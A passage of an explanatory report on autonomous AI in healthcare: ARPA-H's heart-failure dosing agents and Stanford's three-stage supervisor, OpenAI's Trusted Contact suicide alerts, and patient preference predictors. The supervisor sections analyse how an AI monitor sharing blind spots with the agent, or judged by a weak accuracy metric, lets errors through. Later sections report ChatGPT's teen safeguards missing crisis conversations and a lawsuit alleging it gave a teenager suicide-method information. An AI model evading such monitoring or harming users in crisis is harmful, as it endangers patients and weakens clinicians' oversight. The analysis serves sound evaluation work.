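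Updoc also separates conversation from clinical authority. Atman's rules produce the decision, whereas Updoc's, according to ARPA-H, check every action the agent proposes against approved protocols before the agent can carry it out. Clinicians build this rule system. These rules can block a forbidden dose, but if the protocol permits two doses, something else has to choose between them. ARPA-H's short description doesn't explain how Updoc makes that choice.

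Tempus focuses more on monitoring. It plans to extend Olivia, its existing app for patients, to continuously track medical records and home heart-rate monitors and run a deeper analysis when it detects a meaningful change. This could show that a patient is getting worse between blood tests. The agent would also manage symptoms, medicines, exercise sessions and appointments. Neither ARPA-H nor Tempus explains in its announcement how the agent would decide on a dose.

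Explicit rules are easier to inspect than a language model, but they depend on what the model passes to them. Suppose a woman says, "I'm fine, just a bit wobbly when I get out of bed." If the model records that she has no dizziness, the rules engine may correctly apply the rule for a patient without dizziness and raise the dose of a drug that lowers her blood pressure further. A doctor reviewing the engine's log would find no fault in its logic, and would have to listen to the call to find the mistake.

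### Stanford's three-stage supervisor

The supervisor would check what patients tell the agent and what the agent does in response. It could let an action proceed, send it to a clinician or, if the agent's reasoning deteriorates, switch the agent to a restricted "safe mode". Clinicians must now approve an AI system's output before it affects treatment, and ARPA-H wants the supervisor to end that practice. The supervisor would therefore replace much of the advance review that physicians still do in Utah.

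Stanford's design has three stages, each using more computing power than the one before. First an outlier filter looks for unusual cases, then a rule-based screen runs, and finally an auditing agent researches the case in depth. The system gives a reason for its verdict on each claim, and a human can inspect that reason.

Suppose the agent proposes a higher dose of a drug that can increase potassium. The outlier filter might flag the dose as far higher than similar patients receive. If the dose is ordinary, the rule screen might flag that the last potassium test is three months old. If the test is recent and normal, the auditing agent could find in the doctor's notes that the patient had kidney trouble on the same drug two years ago.

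Sending every decision through all three stages would be slow and expensive, but if only suspicious cases reach the auditor, it will miss errors that look ordinary and break no rule. ARPA-H's target is for the supervisor to respond in under one second by the end of the second year, which leaves little time for research. A dose change can usually wait several minutes, but a patient on the phone with chest pain needs an answer at once.

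### When both systems make the same mistake

Suppose the agent makes 100,000 dose decisions and gets 1,000 of them (1%) wrong. A supervisor that misses 10% of errors would let 100 through, or 0.1% of all decisions. This calculation assumes the two systems' errors are independent, meaning the supervisor is no more likely to miss a mistake because the agent made it.

If 200 of the 1,000 errors come from a blind spot that both systems share, the supervisor misses all 200 and 10% of the other 800, so 280 errors get through instead of 100. If half of the agent's errors come from shared blind spots, 550 get through. In general, if *s* is the share of the agent's errors that come from shared blind spots, the remaining error rate is 1% × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × 10%).

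Missing information is one likely source of shared errors. People with heart failure often try to eat less salt, and many salt substitutes contain potassium. If a patient uses one and nobody has recorded it, the agent may raise the dose of a drug that also increases potassium. A supervisor that reads the same records would approve the change, even if it reasons well.

ARPA-H recognizes the danger and requires the teams to develop and train the two systems independently. But it rules out building a *foundation model*, the large general model underneath such systems, from scratch, so the agent and the supervisor may use the same model or models trained on much the same text. Both teams will also receive records from the same health systems and feedback from the clinicians who work there. Atman's rule engine should help because it differs more from a language model than a second language model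 would, but it would still repeat any mistake in the medical guidelines that both systems follow.

The way researchers test the supervisor can hide this problem. If they plant random errors in a set of decisions, the supervisor may catch 90% of them and still miss most of the agent's real errors. They need to test it on mistakes the agent actually made.

By the end of the second year, ARPA-H wants the agent's serious error rate to be below 3% and the supervisor to judge the agent's accuracy with more than 95% success. If success means the share of correct verdicts, a supervisor that approved everything would pass when the agent met its target, because it would be right more than 97% of the time. Evaluators should report separately how many errors the supervisor catches and how many sound decisions it stops.

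### The money, the deadline and the trials

ARPA-H has committed up to $33.7 million for the first year of a four-year, $62.7 million program. The companies must apply to the FDA for authorization within 24 months of their contracts. Atman plans to begin with a single-center study in *shadow mode*, in which the system makes recommendations without acting on them, and to ask the FDA for permission to run a clinical trial at month 12. Tempus, whose award is worth up to $9.5 million, plans a study at several centers.

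The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the systems. Under the January plan, it will first test them on synthetic patients, then compare the agents with cardiologists, using real people or simulated patients. ARPA-H can drop teams after each round. The laboratory is independent of the companies developing the systems, but it is not independent of ARPA-H, because it works under contract to the agency, which wants the program to succeed.

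The Duke Clinical Research Institute leads a group of five health systems and rural clinics that will evaluate both the agents and their supervisor in large trials, the last stage of the work. Manesh Patel, its technical lead, says AI in medicine has "great promise but little proof". Kaiser Permanente, a health system that will receive up to $16 million, plans to test the agents on existing records, then use them in its clinics under cardiologists' oversight. After a pilot, it will run a randomized trial with about 2,500 patients at up to 21 medical centers in Northern California.

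In January's timetable, the large trials start after month 24, when the FDA applications are due. The first applications may therefore rest mainly on simulated patients and smaller studies. Kaiser's trial may also provide little evidence about autonomy, because the agent will help half of the patients and their physicians with treatment decisions. A good result would show that physicians do better with the agent, but the hospital would need a further comparison to learn whether patients are as safe when the physician no longer approves each change.

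### Who answers for an error that both systems miss

If the woman with the salt substitute ends up in hospital, at least four parties contributed. The company designed an agent that didn't ask about salt substitutes, and Stanford designed a supervisor that didn't detect the omission. The health system allowed the agent to raise the dose of that drug without approval, and a clinician prescribed the agent to her.

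The American Medical Association proposes assigning accountability by authority, control, knowledge and ability to prevent harm, which would give each party a different share. The clinician should answer for whether the agent suited this patient and for any warning she ignored, but should bear little responsibility for a dose change she never saw. The health system should answer for the limits it set, and Stanford for the checks its supervisor supposedly performed. The company should still answer for the wrong dose even though the supervisor approved it. Otherwise, the supervisor's presence would give the company a reason to be less careful with its own checks.

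Records from both systems could help investigators trace the failure. ARPA-H also strongly prefers a supervisor with open-source code, which outsiders could inspect. But a hospital that modifies its own copy would be responsible for the change and may lack the staff to test it properly.

*Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* argues that current evidence may support supervised use in selected settings but not autonomous prescribing. It calls for pharmacists to oversee such systems and for hospitals to define accountability clearly. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fierce Healthcare that using autonomous AI for heart care without clear physician oversight raises serious concerns about patient safety.

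### One clinician and 5,000 patients

Reviewing the decisions the supervisor stops also takes clinicians' time. Suppose the agent makes a dose decision every two weeks for each of a clinic's 5,000 patients, or 2,500 decisions a week. With the independent error rates above, 25 decisions are wrong and the supervisor catches 22 or 23. If it also wrongly stops 5% of the sound decisions, it sends the clinic about 146 cases a week. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes about 24 hours. One clinician could do that, but only about 15% of the cases would contain an error, and after weeks of mostly false alarms she might start approving the stopped decisions without much thought.

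She would also need to look for the two or three errors a week that the supervisor misses. If she checked 50 unflagged decisions a week at random, she would find one of these errors about every 19 weeks. She would probably learn more by monitoring potassium levels, falls and hospital admissions across all 5,000 patients, if she could trace an unexpected rise to the agent's decisions and had the authority to stop the agent.

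If safe mode stopped the agent and sent all 2,500 weekly decisions back to the clinic, making them would take more than 400 hours, the work of about ten full-time clinicians. A rural clinic that adopted the agent because it had no cardiologist would not have enough staff. It could leave most doses unchanged for a few days, but a patient whose potassium is already rising may need a lower dose the same day. Before the agent started work, the clinic would therefore need to arrange with another hospital to find those patients and treat them first.

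## Alerting someone else when a user may be in danger

Unlike a heart-failure patient who wants her doses adjusted, someone who tells a chatbot that he wants to die may not want anyone else to know. If he doesn't, and the company behind the chatbot alerts his sister, it acts for his good but against his wishes at that moment, based only on what he typed.

Messages about suicide or self-harm make up a small share of ChatGPT use, but ChatGPT has so many users that the total is large. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million people a week discuss these subjects with it.

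### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user name one person for OpenAI to alert if the user seems to be in danger. It has been available since May 2026. Suppose a man nominates his sister in the settings. She receives an invitation that explains the role, and the feature becomes active only if she accepts within a week. If she declines, he can ask someone else.

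From then on, automated systems check whether he may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests serious danger. If so, ChatGPT tells him that it may notify his sister, encourages him to contact her himself, and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the case, and OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour. If the reviewers agree that the danger may be serious, his sister gets a short message by email, text or app.

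The message tells his sister that he may have discussed suicide in a worrying way and asks her to check in with him. It includes no transcript or details of the chat. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, reviewers see a conversation only after ChatGPT has warned the user that it may notify the contact. The warning gives him a chance to call his sister before OpenAI contacts her. He could also use that time to remove her in the settings, but neither of OpenAI's descriptions explains whether that would stop an alert already under review.

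This is A2 on the five-level autonomy scale because a human approves each alert. But the reviewer works for the operator and has never met the man. The man himself gave standing consent when he set up the feature.

OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises the sister to listen, ask him plainly whether he is thinking about suicide and help him find support. She should call emergency services if he may be in immediate danger, and try someone else who knows him if she can't reach him. The alert leaves out the details, which protects his privacy but also means she can't tell whether he wrote one despairing sentence or described a plan for that night. If the alert arrives at 3 a.m., she may not see it until morning. OpenAI tells users that the feature is not an emergency service and that the contact is not responsible for keeping them safe.

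### Signing up before a crisis

Trusted Contact helps only people who have set it up, and many don't know it exists. When an NPR producer opened her first ChatGPT account, nothing in the process mentioned the feature. She asked the voice assistant about it, and it suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature doesn't yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who are typing and seem to be in distress. That is late to start setting it up, because the feature isn't active until the contact accepts.

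Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that the company should ideally offer it to all users before any emergency. In focus groups run by psychologist Ursula Whiteside, people who had lived with suicidal thoughts or survived an attempt wanted to choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

Other users may never sign up. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, points out that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others. A clinician can work through that belief with them and help them pick the right person, which a settings page can't do. OpenAI says adoption has been "good" but gave NPR no numbers.

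### Alerts to parents

OpenAI offered alerts to parents before it offered them to adults' friends. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can choose to receive alerts about signs of acute distress. OpenAI accepts in *Introducing parental controls* that it will sometimes raise a false alarm, and prefers that to staying silent. It was also working out when to contact the police or other emergency services if a life was in immediate danger and it couldn't reach a parent.

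Teenagers have less say than adults over who is alerted. An adult who fears a relative can nominate someone else, but if a girl is distressed because her father is violent, the alert may go to him. However, a 13-year-old is less able than an adult to judge what help she needs, and her parents are responsible for her safety.

In February 2026 Instagram's owner, Meta, announced that the app would alert parents if their teenager repeatedly searched for terms related to suicide or self-harm, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI to alert 'Trusted Contact' if it detects potential self-harm risk*. Monitoring searches requires the company to read less of what a teenager writes than monitoring conversations would. But searches are weaker evidence of danger, because someone may be searching out of worry about a friend.

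### Facebook's scans and the police

Meta's first system, which Facebook began using in 2017, went much further. It used machine learning to scan posts and live videos for signs that someone might be suicidal. Staff reviewed the flagged content and, in the most urgent cases, asked local emergency services to find the person. Users had not signed up for this and could not opt out. Facebook said in 2018 that it had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year, but it didn't publish how many had been in danger or how the visits turned out.

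Evidence that would justify messaging a relative may be too weak to justify sending the police. If the alert is mistaken, a message to a relative leads to an awkward phone call, but a police visit can frighten the user, expose a private crisis to the neighbors or end with officers taking the user to a hospital against his will.

### Why a fall detector can rely on silence

A smartwatch that detects a hard fall also contacts someone without asking first, but the wearer can stop it. Whether she responds is good evidence of whether she needs help. In the earlier example, the wearer's chance of serious injury was 2%. It rose to 27% if she didn't respond and fell to about 0.2% if she dismissed the alert, because few badly injured people would manage to do that.

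The same check works poorly for suicide. Suppose a man flagged by a detector has an 11% chance of being in danger. ChatGPT asks whether he is safe, and he says he is. If 60% of people in danger would say they are safe, along with 95% of people who aren't in danger, his answer lowers the chance only to about 7%. He may be hiding his intentions because he doesn't want anyone to interfere. An operator that let "I'm fine" cancel the alert would miss many of the people who are in danger.

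The watch can also act faster. It dials within about two minutes, while Trusted Contact may take up to an hour to message the sister because a person reviews the case first. No one reviews the watch's calls before they go out, so emergency dispatchers have to sort out its mistakes, such as the accidental alerts in Wisconsin.

### Why most flags are wrong

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose 1,500 of 1,000,000 users (0.15%) are at risk. The detector has a *sensitivity* of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of people at risk, and a *specificity* of 99%, meaning that it leaves 99% of everyone else unflagged. It flags 1,200 people at risk and misses 300. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people. Only about 11% of the 11,185 flags are correct.

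A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more people. If specificity rose to 99.9% and sensitivity fell to 60%, about 47% of flags would be correct, and the detector would miss 600 people instead of 300. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) acknowledges this tradeoff in a footnote, saying that useful detection requires some false positives. OpenAI hasn't published the sensitivity or specificity of the detector behind Trusted Contact, so the values used here for both are invented.

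The 0.15% comes from the same October 2025 page, where OpenAI estimated the share of active users who, in a given week, had conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". Of the 800 million weekly users reported in Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*, that is 1.2 million people. But the estimate is based on what users wrote, so it would include someone who wasn't in danger but whose words sounded like a plan, and leave out someone who hid one. OpenAI also warned that the figure could change significantly as its methods improved.

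Errors accumulate because the figure is weekly. If the detector wrongly flagged a random 1% of safe users each week, about 41% of them would get at least one false flag in a year. In practice, many flags would fall repeatedly on the same people, such as a novelist writing about a suicide or a nurse asking about her patients. Still, a specificity of 99%, which sounds high for a single test, is far too low for constant monitoring.

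Voluntary enrollment should reduce the share of false alarms. People who have been suicidal before have more reason to sign up, so the danger is probably more common among those enrolled. If 1.5% of them were at risk in a given week, ten times the general rate, 55% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

### What reviewers add, and what they cost

Suppose reviewers see all 11,185 flagged cases in the original example, confirm 90% of the real ones and dismiss 95% of the false ones. The company then sends 1,080 correct alerts and 499 mistaken ones, so 68% of alerts are right instead of 11%. But the reviewers also dismiss 120 people who were at risk, on top of the 300 the detector missed.

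An alert is worth sending if the expected harm it prevents is greater than the expected harm of a needless alert. With an 11% chance of a real emergency, a missed emergency must be more than about eight times as bad as a needless alert to justify sending one. If his sister's call would prevent the harm in only one case in five, the threshold rises to about 42 times. Review lowers it to a little over two times, even with the same one-in-five chance that the call helps. Most people would accept that a missed emergency is that much worse when a life may be at stake, so review makes alerts much easier to justify, provided reviewers are as accurate as in this example.

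Human reviewers may not reliably judge whether a user is in danger. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether ChatGPT's answers in sensitive conversations were good, they agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. Judging an answer differs from judging danger, but both require interpreting the same kind of conversation. A reviewer at OpenAI also can't ask the user a question, hear their voice or call their doctor.

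Review also takes time and money. At ten minutes a case, reviewing 11,185 cases a week takes about 1,860 hours, or 47 full-time staff for every million people enrolled. A company needs more staff to review cases within an hour at night and on weekends. A backlog would be worst when many people are in distress at once, for example after a celebrity's suicide.

Most of the people who lose privacy were never in danger. In the example, strangers read the private conversations of 9,985 such people to help about 1,080 others. The 9,985 agreed to review when they enrolled, but many probably expected a stranger to read their chats only in a real crisis.

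### What tests and trials have found

The most direct test so far is an evaluation of ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI announced in August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media, an organization that monitors children's media, published the evaluation that October. According to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026), testers posed as 13- to 17-year-olds on more than a dozen new accounts and spent up to an hour discussing suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The linked parent accounts received only a handful of alerts. Clinicians judged much of what ChatGPT said in a crisis to be sound, but it often failed to refer users to professional help when it should have.

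OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have happened before the parental controls were fully active. Tom Siegel, who heads the institute, accepts that this could explain some of the missing alerts, since OpenAI told his team that newly linked accounts can take several hours to activate. But he told Infobae (*Alertan que las notificaciones de emergencia de ChatGPT para adolescentes fallan*, 2026) that other accounts had been linked for much longer and still produced no alert. OpenAI could help settle the dispute by publishing when each account became active and how its detector classified each conversation.

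The test suggests that the system can miss long and explicit conversations, but the test was too small to reliably estimate how often this happens. It also can't measure false alarms, because every tester was acting out a crisis. The institute gets some of its money from the OpenAI Foundation, which makes bias against the company less likely. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that its content filter had sometimes failed to block harmful material because it underestimated how serious the material was.

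Research on predicting suicide from data other than conversations gives little reason to expect high accuracy. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed models that mostly used health records and surveys. Most classified people well overall, but at most about 1% of those flagged as likely to die by suicide did so. A chatbot's task is easier in one respect, because it looks for present danger in the person's own words instead of forecasting a death months or years away.

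Schools in the United States have used similar software for years to scan what students write on school accounts and devices. Ayer, Boudreaux and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk*, interviewed people who worked with it. Some school staff said it had identified students in danger whom they would otherwise have missed. But the researchers found very little independent evidence on whether it prevents suicide or how much harm it does.

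The Associated Press examined about 1,200 alerts that one such program, Gaggle, sent to a Kansas school district over ten months, and reported in 2025 that school officials considered almost two-thirds of them non-issues. The alerts covered violence and other dangers as well as suicide. The company's staff review what the software flags before it reaches a school, but many false alarms evidently still get through. In one Florida district, nearly 500 alerts over four years led authorities to hospitalize students involuntarily for psychiatric examination 72 times. Some of those students may have been in real danger. A lawyer who works on such cases told the AP that many children remember the experience as traumatic, and that it doesn't help them.

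No operator has published the most important data on these alerts. OpenAI, for example, has not said how many Trusted Contact alerts it has sent, how many were right, how long reviews actually take, or how users felt afterward. It could survey both the user and the contact a month after an alert. To find out whether alerts help, researchers might offer the feature to a randomly chosen half of new users and compare the two groups. Because suicide is rare, they would probably need to measure something more common, such as hospital treatment for self-harm or whether people in crisis had spoken to someone.

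### A promise to oneself

The best argument for alerting the man's sister is that he asked for this. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering toward them, and he orders the crew to ignore him if he begs for release. Philosophers and psychiatrists call this kind of agreement a *Ulysses contract*. Some people with bipolar disorder write one to authorize treatment they expect to refuse during a manic episode. Similarly, a man who knows how he thinks on his worst nights may have more trust in his judgment on a calm afternoon.

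But a crisis does not automatically end his right to make his own decisions, because someone can think about suicide and still have decision-making capacity. If he has that capacity, an operator that follows his earlier instruction is overriding his later competent choice, which would normally count. He may also have an ordinary reason for changing his mind, such as a quarrel with his sister last month.

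Promises to oneself pose an old puzzle. The person who receives a promise can release the person who made it, so someone who makes a promise to himself can release himself whenever he likes, and it is hard to see how the promise binds him. OpenAI's design has this weakness, if it is one. Unlike Odysseus, who could not untie himself from the mast, a user who has chosen his sister as the person to alert can remove her in the settings at any time.

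OpenAI could make the removal of a contact take effect after 24 hours. The contact would then still be in place if a user tried to remove them on a bad night, but a violent former partner would also stay on someone's account for another day. A better option might be to let users choose a delay when they sign up, with no delay as the default, so that it binds only those who chose it.

Even an alert sent immediately interferes much less with the user's choices than an involuntary hospital stay does. It reveals one fact to one person the user chose, and the user can still refuse to talk to that person. A smaller intrusion needs less justification, so consent given months earlier might be enough for a message but not for a police visit.

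### The duty to help and the fear of speaking

Many people would say that a company has a duty to act when it learns that someone may be about to die, even if that person hasn't enrolled. A friend who received the same message would call them. Therapists may usually break confidentiality to protect a client from immediate danger. OpenAI also invites people to talk about personal problems, so it can't treat what they tell it as outside its concern.

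A therapist, however, knows the client and can question him before deciding. If a company sent the police whenever the reviewers in the earlier example confirmed a flag, 499 people per million users would get a needless visit every week. For someone with no trusted contact, it seems more reasonable to begin with a better conversation and a direct link to a crisis line. The case for going further is stronger when the person describes a specific plan for that night.

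The other worry is that alerts will discourage people from confiding in chatbots. Someone may tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts because it won't tell anyone else. If he expects an alert, he may say nothing or move to a program with no safeguards, and then he gets neither the alert nor a crisis-line number.

Whether alerts do more good than harm depends on how many people they help and how many they deter from disclosing suicidal thoughts. Suppose 10% of people who tell a chatbot about such thoughts get useful help through the crisis line it suggests. If alerts help another 10% of those who still disclose, they do more good than harm unless they deter more than half of the people who would have disclosed. If alerts help only another 2%, deterring one person in six would cancel the benefit. Nobody has published the share helped or the share deterred for ChatGPT.

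Adults who fear an alert can leave Trusted Contact off, so the feature should discourage few of them from speaking openly. Teenagers with linked accounts have more reason to hold back, and their parents may assume that no alerts means nothing is wrong. Telling teenagers exactly what triggers an alert and what their parents will see could make them more willing to speak openly.

### What California requires

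California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. LegiScan's *CA SB243* requires an operator to have a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content before letting the chatbot engage with users. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website. A person injured by a violation can sue for damages (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026).

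Trusted Contact goes beyond SB 243, which does not require an operator to contact a friend, a relative or the police about an adult.

A second law, Adam's Law (SB 1119), adds duties toward children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI, and the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that they allege ChatGPT gave him information about methods he used. OpenAI publicly supported the bill.

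*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that the law covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, which probably includes some general assistants. From July 2027, operators that admit children must refer them to crisis services when needed. When an operator concludes that a child's threat of suicide or self-harm is credible and imminent, it can either alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or offer the child a direct link to a crisis line, such as the national 988 line.

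A California State Senate press release about the bill emphasizes notice to parents, but on Eichen and Leong's reading an operator could comply by referring the child to a crisis line, without telling her parents anything. This would protect a child who is afraid of her parents, but if she won't call the crisis line, no one would know she is in danger. The law could have made notice to a parent the default and allowed the crisis line alone when the child gives a reason to fear that parent.

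The duty also begins only once the operator determines that a threat exists. A detector that misses most threats would rarely trigger the duty, so the operator has little legal incentive to improve it. Independent audits, which Adam's Law also requires, could correct this if auditors test the detector on realistic conversations, as Common Sense Media tried to do.

Starting in July 2027, operators must also report the number of crisis referrals they made to California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year. An operator that sends a hotline number to everyone who sounds sad would report a high count, which would not show how many of those people were in danger or how many called the hotline.

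## Predicting what an incapacitated patient would choose

A patient in a coma can't accept or refuse treatment, so someone else has to decide for her. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman, S, whose heart stopped at home. An ambulance crew revived her, but lack of oxygen had severely damaged her brain. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. Her doctors ask the family whether to continue the feeding or let her die. S left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

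*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of hospitalized adults lacked decision-making capacity when a key medical decision had to be made. Some people prepare for this with an *advance directive*, a document that sets out which treatments they would want or who should decide for them. Most people never write one, and the directives that exist are often too vague to settle the decision at hand. Doctors then usually turn to a *surrogate*, often a close relative, who should use *substituted judgment*, which means choosing as the patient would have chosen.

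Surrogates often wrongly predict what a patient would choose. Researchers test this by giving a healthy person and a relative the same hypothetical cases and comparing their answers. In a systematic review that Funer and Hempeler cite, surrogates misjudged the person's preference in about a third of cases. Many surrogates also find the task distressing and doubt afterward that they chose correctly.

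### Predicting from people like the patient

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*, a statistical model that would estimate what treatment a patient would want. Its developers would survey a large sample of the population about their age, sex, religion, education and values, and about what treatment they would want in various medical situations. They would then train the model to predict people's choices from their characteristics. After a patient lost capacity, staff would enter her characteristics and get the probability that she would want a particular treatment. For S, the model might show that most young women with her background would not want tube feeding to continue.

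Rid and Wendler described three roles for the prediction. It could be one item in the discussion between doctors and family, a weak default that doctors follow unless the surrogate objects, or a strong default that the surrogate can override only with a compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values.

Critics replied that such a model uses the wrong kind of information. If 80% of women like S would refuse tube feeding, stopping it might respect women like her, but her own reasons played no part in the prediction. She could belong to the other 20% because of a belief the survey didn't cover. Besides preferences about treatment, some people also have *process preferences* about who decides for them and how.

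### A model trained on one person

Earp's team, which includes Rid and Wendler, proposed a personalized version to meet the first criticism. Developers would *fine-tune* a large language model, which means training it further, on text by or about the patient. This text could include her medical records, emails, blog posts, social media activity and shopping history. While she still had capacity, she could also answer questionnaires, let her doctor record their conversations, or play a game in which she had to trade longer life against independence. Developers could give medical material more influence by training the model on it more times than on the rest.

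The family could then use the model to predict what S would want, how sure she would be, and how much she would want her relatives involved. It might predict that she would probably want tube feeding to continue, even though most similar women would not.

Ars Technica reported that no hospital had yet deployed such a system, but that an AI researcher, Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, was taking the first steps toward a pilot in the United States. A team in Singapore is developing one for people who still have capacity. The system learns a person's priorities from her answers to scenarios, suggests treatments that fit those priorities, and shows which values led to each suggestion, according to the National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*.

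### What the tests have found

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first working population-based predictor, which used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey on aging. Its developers built three models to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One used demographic data, another used data that hospitals usually have on file, and the third also used richer information about the person's preferences. The developers trained each model on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had used each fifth for testing.

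The best result was 70.6% accuracy, and all three models did better than the participants' partners. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) point out that two of the developers had earlier doubted that language models could soon make such predictions. The Swiss result doesn't refute those doubts, because the team used machine-learning methods simpler than language models.

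Language models can try to infer a patient's priorities from a few earlier choices. Tina Cheng reports in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* that GPT-4 correctly predicted which of two treatments a patient would choose in 70.5% of cases. With five of a patient's answers as examples, it was right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. With ten it reached 64%, and further examples added little. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, which appears to describe the same experiment, explains that the 50 patients were synthetic. The researchers generated them from real people's choices between cancer treatments that differed in survival, side effects on daily life and cost.

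GPT-4 is several generations old, but switching to a newer model may not be the best way to improve these predictions. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 of a person's own decisions about which patient should receive a kidney. The examples led to little or no systematic improvement in the models' predictions of that person's other decisions. A simple neural network trained on the same 20 decisions was right 82% of the time, so the language models made poor use of the information in the examples.

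*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested whether a model takes account of values that the patient has already stated. It used simulated cases based on the notes of health workers who served patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. The first phase used one cancer case and one heart case, and the second used one heart case. An experiment this small can show whether a patient's statement changes a model's advice in those cases, but not whether the model would follow the patient's values across the range of decisions made in a hospital. Following a stated value is also easier than inferring one that nobody recorded.

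If the patient's data aren't relevant to the decision, the prediction depends on the model's own tendencies. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave 12 models the same 50 clinical cases and later repeated the test with a newer OpenAI model. It concludes that the values reflected in a model's choices are specific to its version. Updating the model could therefore reverse a prediction about S even if nobody has learned anything new about her.

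The Singapore team reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype described in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025). But people may agree with a reasonable suggestion they would not have come up with themselves, so agreement is weaker evidence than correctly predicting a choice the model hasn't seen.

The other figure, 85%, comes from a study in which researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and had a language model answer a social survey as each of them would. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85% is the model's accuracy divided by how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people gave the same answer 80% of the time, the model matched them on 68% of answers, about as often as a surrogate matches a patient. Marchegiani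 (2026) adds in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that the model was given the interview transcript when it answered, whereas a fine-tuned model would have to rely on its training.

### When most people choose the same way

An accuracy of 70% can be very useful or useless, depending on how many people make each choice. Suppose 70 out of 100 people want resuscitation and 30 don't. A rule that predicts that everyone wants resuscitation is right 70% of the time but wrong about all 30 people who don't.

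A model might correctly identify 50 of the 70 people who want resuscitation and 20 of the 30 who don't. It would also be right 70% of the time, and unlike the simple rule, it would distinguish between people. But it would predict refusal for 40 people, 20 of whom want resuscitation. If doctors acted on its predictions, they would let those 20 die against their wishes, whereas the simple rule would lead to 30 unwanted resuscitations and no unwanted deaths.

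Comparing the model with relatives doesn't solve this problem. A partner who tries to pick out the exceptions may be right 65% of the time, and so be less accurate than a rule that ignores the individual. To judge the Swiss models, a hospital would need to know how many participants wanted resuscitation, and how often each model was right about those who did and those who didn't.

One of the two errors is also worse than the other, as with a fall detector. If withholding a wanted resuscitation is nine times as bad as giving an unwanted one, doctors should withhold it only when the probability that the patient would refuse is above 90%. Doctors could use a model that gives calibrated probabilities for the few patients above 90% and rely on other evidence for the rest. They couldn't do this with a model that gives only a yes or no, because it doesn't distinguish a 51% probability from a 95%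 one.

The training data may also skew the model's predictions. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have orders not to resuscitate. This reflects both cultural differences and a history of mistrust, which a model trained on such orders could not separate. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the orders on file agreed with patients' stated preferences in only 30.2% of cases. A model trained on hospital orders may therefore predict what doctors write down rather than what patients would choose.

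### What 12 pairs can establish

An August 2026 study that used dilemmas for training reported 81.7% accuracy with 12 patient-surrogate pairs. That is well above the usual figure for surrogates, but with only 12 patients, chance could have affected the result a lot. If accuracy varied between patients with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the true average could be anywhere from about 69% to 94%, and the lower end is no better than the Swiss models. Asking each patient more questions would measure accuracy for these 12 people more precisely, but we would learn little about anyone else.

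An advantage of studying pairs is that the predictor and the relative can answer the same questions about the same person. But if the two were equally good, the predictor would still beat the relative in at least nine of 12 pairs about 7% of the time, so winning ten would be more convincing evidence that the predictor is better.

A small study can also miss the patients for whom the method fails. Even if the method worked acceptably for all 12 patients, it could fail for up to 22% of patients in general, by the same reasoning as for rare harms in Utah. Patients who take part with a relative differ from those who have no close family, for whom a predictor might matter most. A study of 12 pairs can show that the procedure is workable and worth a larger trial.

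### Unnecessary or unhelpful

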